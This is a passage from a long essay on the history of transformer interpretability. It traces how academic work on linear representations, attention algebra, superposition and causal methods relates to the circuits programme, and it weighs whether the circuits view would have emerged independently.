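| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

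Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe finds but the model doesn't use, at least at this layer. Deleting them slightly improved predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property hurt predictions. The readable but unused "Spanish" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a similar case.

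The 87-point drop for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it seems. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions is nearly as destructive. When the words were masked, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% with either kind of removal. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. The evidence for part of speech is more convincing, because accuracy on masked words was 6.0% after removing the fine labels, compared with 24.7% after removing random directions.

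Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the property itself by supplying the correct labels again and retraining the output layer. When the words were visible, accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached 73.8%.

### Relations as affine maps

An offset adds the same vector to every word. A more flexible way to represent a relation is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one such map per relation can stand in for most of a model's computation:

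$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, such as "France", and $o$ is the state from which the model predicts the answer. They computed $W$ and $b$ from the model's derivatives at a few example subjects, so the map is a local approximation of the model, not a separately trained probe. They call a map faithful if it leads to the same next token as the full model.

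The linear maps predicted the model's answers on most relations, with clear exceptions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched its answers in more than 6% of cases. GPT-J has learned these facts, so it must retrieve them in a less linear way.

Part of the difference may be due to how common a fact is. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear maps tend to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and to fail for rarer ones. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) repeats the faithfulness test on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Relations whose hidden states fit an affine map better also had more faithful maps, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. But a map can look faithful only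 because both it and the model keep giving the same default answer.

### Directions for reading and for steering

Park and colleagues gave the linear representation hypothesis a formal definition in 2023. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state for a text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. For a pair of tokens that differ in one concept, the softmax then gives

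$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, that direction works as a probe for gender, but it isn't necessarily the right vector to add to change only the output's gender.

Suppose gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and English–French pairs by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of both contrasts by 1, so it makes the output more French as well as more feminine. Adding (1, −1) raises gender by 1 and leaves language alone. Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of direction with a matrix $M$, which defines what they call the causal inner product. In this example,

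$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

So $M$ maps each concept's reading direction to the steering direction that affects only that concept. For a real model, they estimate $M$ from the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Ordinary angles wouldn't work, because stretching all the unembedding vectors and compensating in the hidden states can change the angles without changing any prediction. Likewise, stretching an attention head's queries and compensating in its keys leaves its attention scores unchanged.

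In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. The directions for concepts that can vary independently were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. Lee and colleagues note that this is weaker support than it seems, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, and the rescaling itself can make directions nearly perpendicular.

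In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in a simplified model of language, learning the log-odds of the next token produces linear directions for concepts, much as fitting co-occurrence statistics does in word vectors. They conclude that this linearity doesn't depend on the architecture. If they are right, a concept's direction reflects the text and the prediction task more than the transformer.

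### Which concepts, and where

The formal results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the model, and nobody has explained the mismatch. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 studies that found the middle layers clearest for political leaning and, in a 28-layer model, for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, which researchers could read and steer best at layer 15.

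Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

This flexibility makes the general hypothesis hard to refute. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but defenders of the weak one can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and set of texts for each claim, and whether the model uses the concept or it is only readable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis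 Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that researchers should also state when two representations count as the same. For instance, rotations preserve a right angle between two concepts, but other invertible changes of coordinates may not, so the angle means nothing if all such changes are allowed.

### Days on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong version comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, in order, around a circle. An idealised version places day $t$, counting Monday as 0, at

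$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi t}{7},\ \sin \frac{2\pi t}{7}\right)$$

No single direction captures this, since Tuesday and Sunday, for example, are both at 0.62 along the horizontal axis. Moving one day later is a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which can be written as a matrix. It isn't a fixed offset, because going from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78) and going from Thursday to Friday adds (0, −0.87). The relation is therefore linear in Hernandez and colleagues' sense but not in Mikolov's.

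A plane may just hold two separate concepts, such as latitude and longitude, so a two-dimensional feature is not necessarily a real counterexample. Engels and colleagues therefore require that no rotation or shift splits the feature into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The circle of days came close to meeting this standard. By altering the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the models use them to calculate with days and months. Engels and colleagues still call the circle linear in one respect, because it lies in a flat, two-dimensional subspace.

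They also found that the circle represents time continuously, with the early hours of a day shifted towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and concluded that the days are seven separate states. At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the hidden state for a day steadily around the circle. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

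They also found no meaning in the positions between days on the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Almost all the variation due to the hour was outside the plane of the circle. To test whether the small movement mattered, they had the model predict when a train would leave. Moving the day along the circle hardly affected the predicted hour, but changing the part of the vector outside that plane shifted it by one to two hours.

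When a text left the day ambiguous, the hidden state mostly moved along a line through one of the days, like a spoke, rather than around the circle. This looks more like the original hypothesis, in which each day has a direction and the length along it represents how strongly that day applies, except that the seven directions share one plane. The circular order may matter less than it appears to. Gupta and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which circles arise from statistical regularities in the data, and in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle to compute.

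## How independent the academic work was

Elhage and colleagues cited Levy and Goldberg's 2014 result on word vectors to explain what a transformer with no layers learns. Omer Levy, a co-author of that result, later co-wrote three of the academic papers closest to the circuits view: the 2019 study of BERT's attention by Clark and colleagues, the paper in which Michel and colleagues write multi-head attention as a sum over heads, and the 2020 paper on key-value memories. The academic work and the circuits work therefore share some history, and finding the same idea in both doesn't show that it arose separately in each.

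### Four kinds of independence

People use "independent" for several different relations between two pieces of research:

- One group published before the other had made anything public. Michel and colleagues wrote attention as a sum over heads in May 2019, ten months before Distill's series on circuits in vision models began.
- One group published later but did not know of the other's work. The 2020 paper on key-value memories may be a case of this, since it appeared four months after the logit lens and doesn't cite it.
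- One group knew of the other's work but had its own reasons and methods. The 2022 paper on sub-updates fits this description best.
- One group built on the other's work, as Ferrando and Voita did when they combined the residual stream with sums over tokens.

Independence can also hold in only one direction. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis in April 2020, so they can't have taken it from the later framework paper by Elhage and colleagues. But Elhage and colleagues knew of norm-based analysis by the time they published.

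Publication dates don't always show who had an idea first. Elhage and colleagues say the framework grew out of about a year of conversations and experiments, so some of it may be older than the path expansion that Dong and colleagues published in March 2021. The academic papers of 2019 predate all of that work.

A missing citation is weaker evidence of independence than an early date. Researchers may leave out a work because they have never heard of it, think it irrelevant, or don't usually cite blog posts.

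Publication dates don't help show whether work after December 2021 was independent. Anyone could read the framework paper by then, and its terms spread through courses, forums and conversation, so the same ideas in a later paper may come from Elhage and colleagues even if the paper doesn't cite them.

Later citations can also exaggerate how much academic work owes to Anthropic, because a student who learns the field from popular guides and course notes may cite Anthropic for something academics published first. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. One such guide, by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the framework paper, attributes activation patching to the ROME paper of 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the framework paper with introducing the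 output-value and query-key circuits. That paper introduced the names, but Cordonnier and colleagues had already merged both pairs of matrices in 2019.

### Dates and citations

The table gives the earliest academic statement of each idea among the works discussed so far, dated by the work's first public version. Older statements may exist. All the circuits statements are from the framework paper of December 2021.

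| Idea | Earliest academic statement | Form in the framework paper | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings approximate word statistics | Levy and Goldberg, 2014 | Zero-layer model | Elhage and colleagues cite it |
| Attention is a sum over heads | Michel and colleagues, May 2019 | Independent, additive heads | Not named in the framework paper's text |
| Each head has two merged matrices | Cordonnier and colleagues, November 2019 | Output-value and query-key circuits | Elhage and colleagues cite it, for the link with convolution |
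| Attention weights need vector lengths | Kobayashi and colleagues, April 2020 | Value-weighted attention patterns | Elhage and colleagues cite it; it cites no circuits work |
| Neurons act as keys and values | Geva and colleagues, December 2020, after a 2019 design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Short appendix on neurons, without the memory comparison | It cites no circuits work; not named in the framework paper's text |
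| Internal vectors give token scores | Geva and colleagues, December 2020, after the logit lens of August 2020 | Direct effects on the logits | Elhage and colleagues discuss the logit lens; Geva and colleagues do not cite it |
| Attention layers expand into paths | Dong and colleagues, March 2021 | Path expansion | Elhage and colleagues cite it |
| Layer normalisation is linear apart from a scale | Kobayashi and colleagues, September 2021 | Appendix on normalisation | The appendix names no source |
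| Heads' weights give tables of token pairs | Dar and colleagues, September 2022 | Expanded output-value and query-key matrices | The framework paper came first |
| Heads in different layers compose | None before the framework paper | Induction heads | The framework paper came first |

A "not named" entry in the table shows little about whether the framework paper's authors knew a work. Most of the paper's citations are numbers rather than names, so the authors may even have cited the work without mentioning it in a sentence.

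The entries for the key-value paper are more informative because Geva and colleagues had time to revise it. The September 2021 version came a year after the logit lens and five months after the Distill series ended, yet it cites neither. They credit the memory comparison to Sukhbaatar's papers of 2015 and 2019, and cite earlier work on language and vision for the practice of studying a neuron through the inputs that activate it most. Dating the paper by its conference appearance in November 2021 would shorten its lead over the framework paper from a year to a month.

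Kobayashi and colleagues also cited no circuits work, and the October 2020 version of their paper didn't cite the logit lens, though it was available by then. They described Brunner and colleagues' "effective attention" as similar to their proposal, so norm-based analysis was a new measure but had an academic predecessor.

By 2022, Geva and colleagues were citing the circuits programme. They credit Elhage and colleagues with viewing a token's hidden state as an "information stream", and call their own work "reverse-engineering", a term that describes the programme's aim and doesn't appear in their 2020 paper. But for the projection onto the vocabulary, they cite only their own earlier paper, which had already applied it at every layer. The circuits programme seems to have influenced how they described their approach more than the approach itself.

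The Bau Lab notes describe the study by Dar and colleagues as the second of two papers that follow up the framework paper and extend it to feed-forward layers. If the first is the 2022 paper on sub-updates, "follow up" overstates how much it drew on the framework paper, given where its authors say the projection came from. The description fits the study by Dar and colleagues better, since its attention tables match those in the framework paper. The four-term decomposition by Mickus and colleagues came out in June 2022, so its date can't establish independence either.

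### What the framework authors claimed as new

Elhage and colleagues made few claims to priority. They wrote that their mathematical observations mostly "aren't in themselves novel" and called the path expansion of Dong and colleagues the most striking precedent. They also credited a paper by Shazeer and colleagues with expressing the tensor structure of attention in another form. Where they knew of no precedent, they assumed some researchers who had thought hard about transformers already knew the result. They considered their own contribution to be using this mathematics to reverse-engineer models.

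They acknowledged a similar debt for attention heads, writing that they had followed the lead of earlier papers and benefited from them. Unlike the models in most of these studies, theirs were very small and predicted the next token rather than masked words. But they thought the largest difference was in goals, since earlier researchers had described attention patterns empirically and they wanted a mechanistic account of the model from input to output.

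Elhage and colleagues took up the academic dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and could say under what conditions they do, at least in simple, attention-only models. They argue that a head's attention pattern in these models is a good guide to what the head does as long as it acts alone, but can mislead when one head changes another's queries, keys or values. For instance, an induction head's pattern shows which earlier token it is about to copy, but someone who looked at each head's pattern separately would misunderstand the role of the previous-token head that makes this copying possible.

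Saphra and Wiegreffe disagree about the goals, arguing that the circuits approach was new in computer vision but that in language its goals and methods directly continued existing research. The key-value paper supports them, since Geva and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand the mechanism of transformers, not interpret individual predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues planned to extend their analysis from attention to the whole architecture.

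For many of the papers in the table, though, Elhage and colleagues are right that the goals differed, but they differed by less than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. Michel and colleagues wanted to remove heads, and Dong and colleagues wanted to prove a bound. No academic paper in the table from before December 2021 tries to use a trained language model's weights to derive its behaviour all the way from input tokens to output tokens. Elhage and colleagues managed this only for tiny models without feed-forward layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the account of induction heads would fail a strict end-to-end standard, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern or how it turns what it has copied into a prediction.

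### The logit lens

The logit lens came from outside both groups. The blogger nostalgebraist, who did not co-write the Distill series, published it on LessWrong, a non-academic forum where people discuss AI risk among other topics. It had more visible influence on the circuits programme. Elhage and colleagues write that it explores the same linear structure they rely on, and they present their own method as a different response to the same observation. They reasoned that because the stream is only a sum of outputs from heads and neurons, one might as well multiply each component's weights through to the logits instead of projecting the whole stream, and then continue back towards the input.

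Geva and colleagues may have reached vocabulary projection through research on early exit. Their 2022 paper cites a good deal of this research, including Elbayad's translation models. Tal Schuster, a co-author of one of the early-exit papers they cite, gave feedback on both the 2020 and 2022 papers. This evidence is circumstantial, because the 2020 paper introduces the projection without naming a source. The idea is also simple enough that they could have thought of it independently, since it only involves applying the model's output matrix to another vector.

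Saphra and Wiegreffe place the lens in the academic tradition of probing, describing it as a probe that reflects the model's own processing. That describes the method well, but they aren't making a claim about where nostalgebraist got the idea.

### Common ancestors

The largest common cause of similarities between the papers is the transformer architecture. Anyone who correctly splits the output matrix into blocks gets the same sum over heads, so agreement on that equation isn't evidence that two groups had contact. The names and comparisons each group chose are better evidence of whether they did, because each could easily have chosen others.

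The descriptions of feed-forward layers suggest that the work had separate origins. Geva and colleagues write about keys, values and memory coefficients, all terms from memory networks. Elhage and colleagues write about neurons with input and output weights, and recommend studying them the way the Distill series studied neurons in vision models. Before the two groups cited each other, Geva and colleagues also described the residual connection as a way to refine a prediction, while Elhage and colleagues described it as a communication channel with limited bandwidth.

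Both descriptions have roots in older work on residual connections. Elhage and colleagues trace the residual stream to highway networks and LSTMs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and then to the residual networks used in vision. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed the idea of refinement for highway and residual networks in 2016. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks is close to the title of Veit and colleagues' paper on vision models.

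Residual networks can't fully account for the linear view, however. Elhage and colleagues note that ordinary residual networks apply non-linear functions to the residual stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. The transformer's stream is unusual because it is linear apart from normalisation, and the virtual weights of the circuits view depend on this linearity.

Memory networks seem to have influenced only the academic side, which helps to explain why Elhage and colleagues don't discuss neurons as stored pairs of patterns and predictions, as the key-value account does. They do compare the stream's dimensions to memory, but they mean that information stays there until a layer deletes it.

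Research on word vectors influenced both lines of work. Elhage and colleagues took Levy and Goldberg's result and the term "skip-trigram" from that research. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace several later methods to word-vector arithmetic, including steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. On the academic side, Yoav Goldberg, Levy's co-author in 2014, also co-wrote the papers on removing concepts from hidden states and the 2022 paper on sub-updates.

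The academic papers aren't fully independent of one another either, so the eight ideas with earlier academic statements represent far fewer than eight separate discoveries. Except for the design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, every academic entry in the table that predates the framework paper comes from one of three groups of co-authors: Levy's, Kobayashi's, or that of Cordonnier and Loukas, who wrote the paper on merged matrices and, with Dong, the one on paths.

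### Two communities that became one field

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how two groups could study similar questions with so little contact. Researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They founded their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the field's main conference added a track on the subject in 2020.

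The other group started in computer vision. Chris Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in the Distill series, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Many people regarded vision as the core of machine learning at the time. Saphra found that, at a major machine learning conference in 2020, papers citing the leading vision conference outnumbered those citing any language processing conference by more than three to one. When Olah and several colleagues turned to language models at Anthropic, there was already a literature on interpreting them.

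A community then grew up around their work, and many of its members joined from outside machine learning because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics didn't know the community existed. When its members began to publish at conferences, academics publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing probing and ignoring about five years of earlier work.

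Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broad technical sense covers any research on a model's internals. The word can also refer to work by the community that grew out of the circuits programme, or to interpretability research in general. In the broad technical sense, Kobayashi and Geva were doing mechanistic interpretability in 2020. Their work counts as independent of mechanistic interpretability only if the term refers to the community.

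Saphra and Wiegreffe also assign papers to communities by their lead authors' background and professional networks. This suits a social history, but it can't show that ideas stayed within each group. The framework paper doesn't fit complete separation, since it discusses BERTology at length, recommends a review of it, and thanks two outside researchers with links to that literature for their correspondence. They were Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored a 2019 study of BERT's geometry that Kobayashi and colleagues also cite, and Peter Hase, who later tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit that fact. The complaints Saphra and Wiegreffe collected date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the one they describe in most detail is about a different paper.

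Nanda, who is on the circuits side, did not strictly define mechanistic interpretability in the 2022 guide, but wrote that it felt distinct because of its culture and research taste. Nanda later conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers' efforts to publish in academic venues had not extended to the venues that specialise in interpreting language models. Nanda and Olah gave Saphra and Wiegreffe feedback on their paper.

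The separation has since become much weaker. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and in 2024 Mor Geva and Nanda were among the organisers of a workshop on the subject at a major machine learning conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that academics had practical reasons to adopt the label, since it attracted students and grants. A paper's use of "mechanistic" after about 2023 is therefore poor evidence of which tradition its ideas came from.

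## Would the circuits view have appeared without the circuits programme?

By December 2021, academics had already written down most of the circuits view's equations. Since then the two communities have mixed too much for later papers to show what academics would have done alone. Suppose that neither the Distill series nor Anthropic's papers on transformers had appeared, and that the people behind them had worked on something else. The case that the circuits view would have emerged anyway rests on four premises:

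1. People outside the programme stated each element of the view.
2. Those statements did not depend on the programme.
3. Someone outside would have joined the elements into one account of how a trained model computes its output.
4. This would have happened soon enough for the delay to matter little.

All four premises have to be true, so the case can be weak even if each one is plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

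### Equations that follow from the architecture

Premise 1 is easy to support for additive heads, the output-value map, sums over paths and vocabulary projection, because each was clearly stated outside the programme before the framework paper. Vocabulary projection was stated twice.

But these formulas take only a few lines to derive from the transformer's design, so agreement on them is weak evidence that academics would also have found the harder elements.

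The harder parts of the circuits view are claims about what training produces. For example, the formulas allow a head to use the output of an earlier head, but only experiments can show whether trained heads do this and for what purpose.

### Induction heads

The main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text begins "red fox saw red":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
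|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | saw | red |
| Copied from the previous position | – | red | fox | saw |

A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it, which produces the bottom row. At position 4, a head in the second layer attends to position 2, where the copied token matches the current one, "red". It copies the token at position 2, "fox", which makes "fox" more likely to come next. One head can't do this alone, because without the first head nothing at position 2 records that "red" came before "fox".

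Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other is useless. The heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the second head's query-key map, applied to what the first head copies, should match identical tokens, and its output-value map should raise the logit of the token it attends to. Every induction head in the model passed their eigenvalue test for both. They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong composition, but strong composition alone gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

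None of the pre-December 2021 academic papers considered so far describes such a pair of heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of individual heads by explaining how two heads interact. Their judgement carries extra weight because their main argument is about how much the circuits work continued existing research.

In hindsight, parts of the mechanism appear in earlier work. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that four of BERT's heads put most of their attention on the previous token, and Voita and colleagues found similar heads in translation models. These now look like the first half of an induction head, but nobody at the time described the second half. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes the general mistake of looking back at the steps that led to a surprising result and concluding that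 the discovery was imminent.

The lack of an academic counterpart does not settle the question, however, because once Elhage and colleagues had published, anyone likely to find induction heads could read about them instead. Academics had four and a half years between the first transformer and the framework paper, but for much of that time they mainly studied BERT, which fills in masked words and has less need to continue a sequence. Interest in how models learn from their prompts grew after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. If we count from then, academics had about a year and a half to find induction heads before the programme did.

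Some of the programme's progress also involved luck. Elhage and colleagues' composition diagram was meant to show how strongly any two heads interact, but a bug made it show how much a later head's query uses the directions an earlier head writes to. An induction head should do exactly this, so the diagram highlighted the right heads and hid most other composition. The main finding still held after they fixed the bug.

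### Superposition and the charge of rediscovery

Academic predecessors are easier to find for superposition. Stephen Casper pointed out several in *EIS V* (2023), a detailed version of the charge that the circuits programme repeated earlier work. Casper argued that AI safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He had co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 sections, of which only one was on circuits and four consisted largely of work from the safety community.

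According to Casper, research on superposition and polysemantic neurons mostly repeats research on "entanglement", a term that Bengio and colleagues used in 2012 for representations that mix several factors across neurons. Arora and colleagues already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 for word vectors that combine several meanings. Casper also cites a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions.

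Entanglement differs slightly from superposition, though. Suppose two neurons represent one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so the representation is entangled, but adding or subtracting the two neurons' values recovers each concept exactly.

Suppose the two neurons have to represent three concepts, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is active, the dot product of its vector with the neurons' values is 1, while the other two vectors give −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero then gives the right answer. But if the first two concepts are active together, each gives only 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition works well only when few concepts are active at once. Entanglement can occur even when many concepts are active at once, and even when there are no more concepts than neurons.

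Arora and colleagues' work is a much closer match. They treated an ambiguous word's vector as a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, and recovered the meanings with sparse coding, which describes each vector using a few items from a large set. The other half of the idea, that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, also had an academic source. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2020 paper by Mu and Andreas for it, alongside the Distill series. They also list academic papers on sparse representations from 2018 onwards.

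By 2020, academics had published both the observation about neurons and a way of explaining it, but in separate papers. The programme applied the explanation to neurons and, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated it in small trained networks. Someone else could plausibly have made that connection. Superposition therefore supports premise 1 much better than induction heads do.

Casper acknowledges that the Distill researchers seem to have known the literature on entanglement, and that the 2022 paper discussed related work much more thoroughly. But Casper makes a similar complaint about another of the programme's 2022 papers, which described a way to make neurons in the same layer compete so that each would represent fewer things. The idea was old, and AlexNet, a 2012 vision network, had already used a form of it.

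The comments on Casper's post contain several replies:

- One commenter objected to Casper's claim that explaining a network's mechanisms is much like program synthesis, which means generating a program automatically from a description or examples. Researchers on circuits might learn from that field, but calling their work a reinvention of it was "far too strong".
- Another thought that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself.
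- A third agreed with Casper and added an example. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, seemed closely related to academic work on causal abstraction that safety researchers had not engaged with deeply.

Casper, who posts as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but argued that in this case it had caused confusion and isolated researchers from each other. Casper added that disentanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret.

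If Casper is right, some of the programme's ideas could have appeared without it. But the same history shows that related ideas can sit in separate literatures for years, under different names, without anyone connecting them. That is a problem for premise 3, which requires someone to have combined them.

### The same algebra for different purposes

Premise 2 holds well for the separate pieces. Most of the academic formulas came from research on pruning, memory networks or the theory of attention, and several predate all of the programme's work. The premise fails for the attempts to combine these pieces. Dar and colleagues interpreted both attention heads and feed-forward layers in terms of vocabulary in 2022, but they had read the framework paper, so their work can't show that academics would have combined the pieces without that paper.

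Before that paper, the two sides used the same equations very differently:

| Algebra | Academic use | Use in the framework paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over heads | Score heads and remove the least important | Trace each head's effect on the logits |
| Output-value map | Prove that attention can perform convolution, and measure each token's contribution | Find heads that copy tokens |
| Query-key product | Make the matrices smaller | Find which tokens attend to which |
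| Sum over paths | Prove that attention alone makes tokens alike | Read patterns of three tokens from the weights |

Cordonnier and Loukas had several of the pieces, as did Omer Levy, but neither case led to the circuits view. This suggests that it took more than having the pieces in one place. With their co-authors, Cordonnier and Loukas had merged both pairs of matrices by 2019 and expanded attention layers into paths by March 2021. They had nearly all the algebra for the framework paper's account of attention, and they used it to compress models and prove theorems. Levy had co-written papers on the sum over heads and on feed-forward layers as memories.

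Historians of economics have similarly disputed who anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. Don Patinkin proposed a test based on a work's "central message". As *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes, he used it to reject the claims of Michał Kalecki and the Stockholm School. If the framework paper's central message is that one can read a model's algorithms from its weights, then by this test the academic papers with the same algebra did not anticipate it.

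But the result depends on who decides what the central message is. If the message is that a transformer adds up separate contributions from its parts, the academic papers anticipated it. *Keynes's German Contenders* also objects that Patinkin's approach neglects the established sociological theory of knowledge. INSEAD Knowledge reports that social scientists have argued for decades about when two people have had the same idea, since people may reach an idea in different ways and describe it in different words.

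Patinkin's test is more useful for judging whether academics would have joined the pieces. They already had the sum over heads, but had not set out to use it to explain a whole model, even a small one. The stated aims of Geva and colleagues and of Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that some were moving that way, but the best evidence comes from research that used little of this algebra.

### Other academic routes to mechanisms

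Three lines of academic work between 2020 and 2021 tried to explain what happens inside a model in terms of causes or algorithms.

In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This method measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They gave GPT-2 phrases such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". They then ran the model with "man" in place of "nurse", recorded the value of one neuron, and inserted that value into the original run. The change in the two probabilities measures how much of the effect passes through that neuron. They found that the model's gender bias was concentrated in a small part of the network.

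Geiger and colleagues published a related method in 2021, based on the theory of causal abstraction. It tests a hypothesis about the steps a network uses. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third. For the input 1, 2, 3 the intermediate sum would be 3, and for 4, 5, 6 it would be 9. A researcher can copy the hidden state thought to hold this sum from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it does so for many pairs of inputs, the hypothesis describes a real step in the computation. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model that judged logical relations between sentences.

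The third line is RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its operation `select` decides which positions attend to which, and `aggregate` combines values from the selected positions. This is the same division as between the query-key and output-value maps. One can even write an induction head in two lines:

```
shifted = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
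output  = aggregate(select(shifted, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line gives each position the token before it. The second finds a position where that earlier token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. This assumes the current token has occurred only once before. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for tasks such as sorting and counting, and used them to predict how many layers and heads a transformer would need.

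Given these three lines of work, academics would very likely have studied mechanisms in language models without the programme. They had causal tests by 2020, including the first uses of activation patching on neural networks, and a language for describing transformer algorithms by mid-2021.

It is less clear that this research would have led to the circuits view. Mediation analysis finds components that matter for a behaviour but doesn't explain how their weights produce it. Causal abstraction tests an existing hypothesis. RASP makes hypotheses easier to write down, but someone still has to guess which program a model has learned, and a language model could contain many that nobody would think to write. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams and copying heads by searching the weights for large entries and patterns, without having to specify the behaviour first.

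The routes could have met, because an induction head is a natural hypothesis to write in RASP and test with an intervention. By early 2023, researchers had started to combine such tools. Elhage and colleagues' list of follow-up work includes a compiler by Lindner and colleagues that turns programs into transformers, and a study that uses causal scrubbing to describe induction heads more precisely. But this was after the framework paper had given researchers a mechanism to work on.

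Casper describes other routes that would have led further away from circuits. Researchers had extracted decision trees from networks, distilled networks into programs in special-purpose languages, and translated network architectures into symbolic graphs. Casper thought some of this work was closer to the safety community's goals than that community's own work, because it was automatic and didn't rely on people guessing each mechanism. If academics had followed these routes, they might have developed mechanistic explanations that made little use of the residual stream or of separate heads.

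*The quest for the right mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows what a field organised around academic causal methods might have looked like. The survey sorts interpretability research by the kind of unit that carries a causal effect and by how researchers search for that unit. Mueller and colleagues argue that this gives the field a more coherent history and helps researchers choose methods. In such a field, heads and neurons would be two kinds of unit among others, not necessarily the natural parts of a transformer. But they wrote the survey after the communities had largely merged, so it can't show what would have happened without the circuits programme.

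### How long it would have taken

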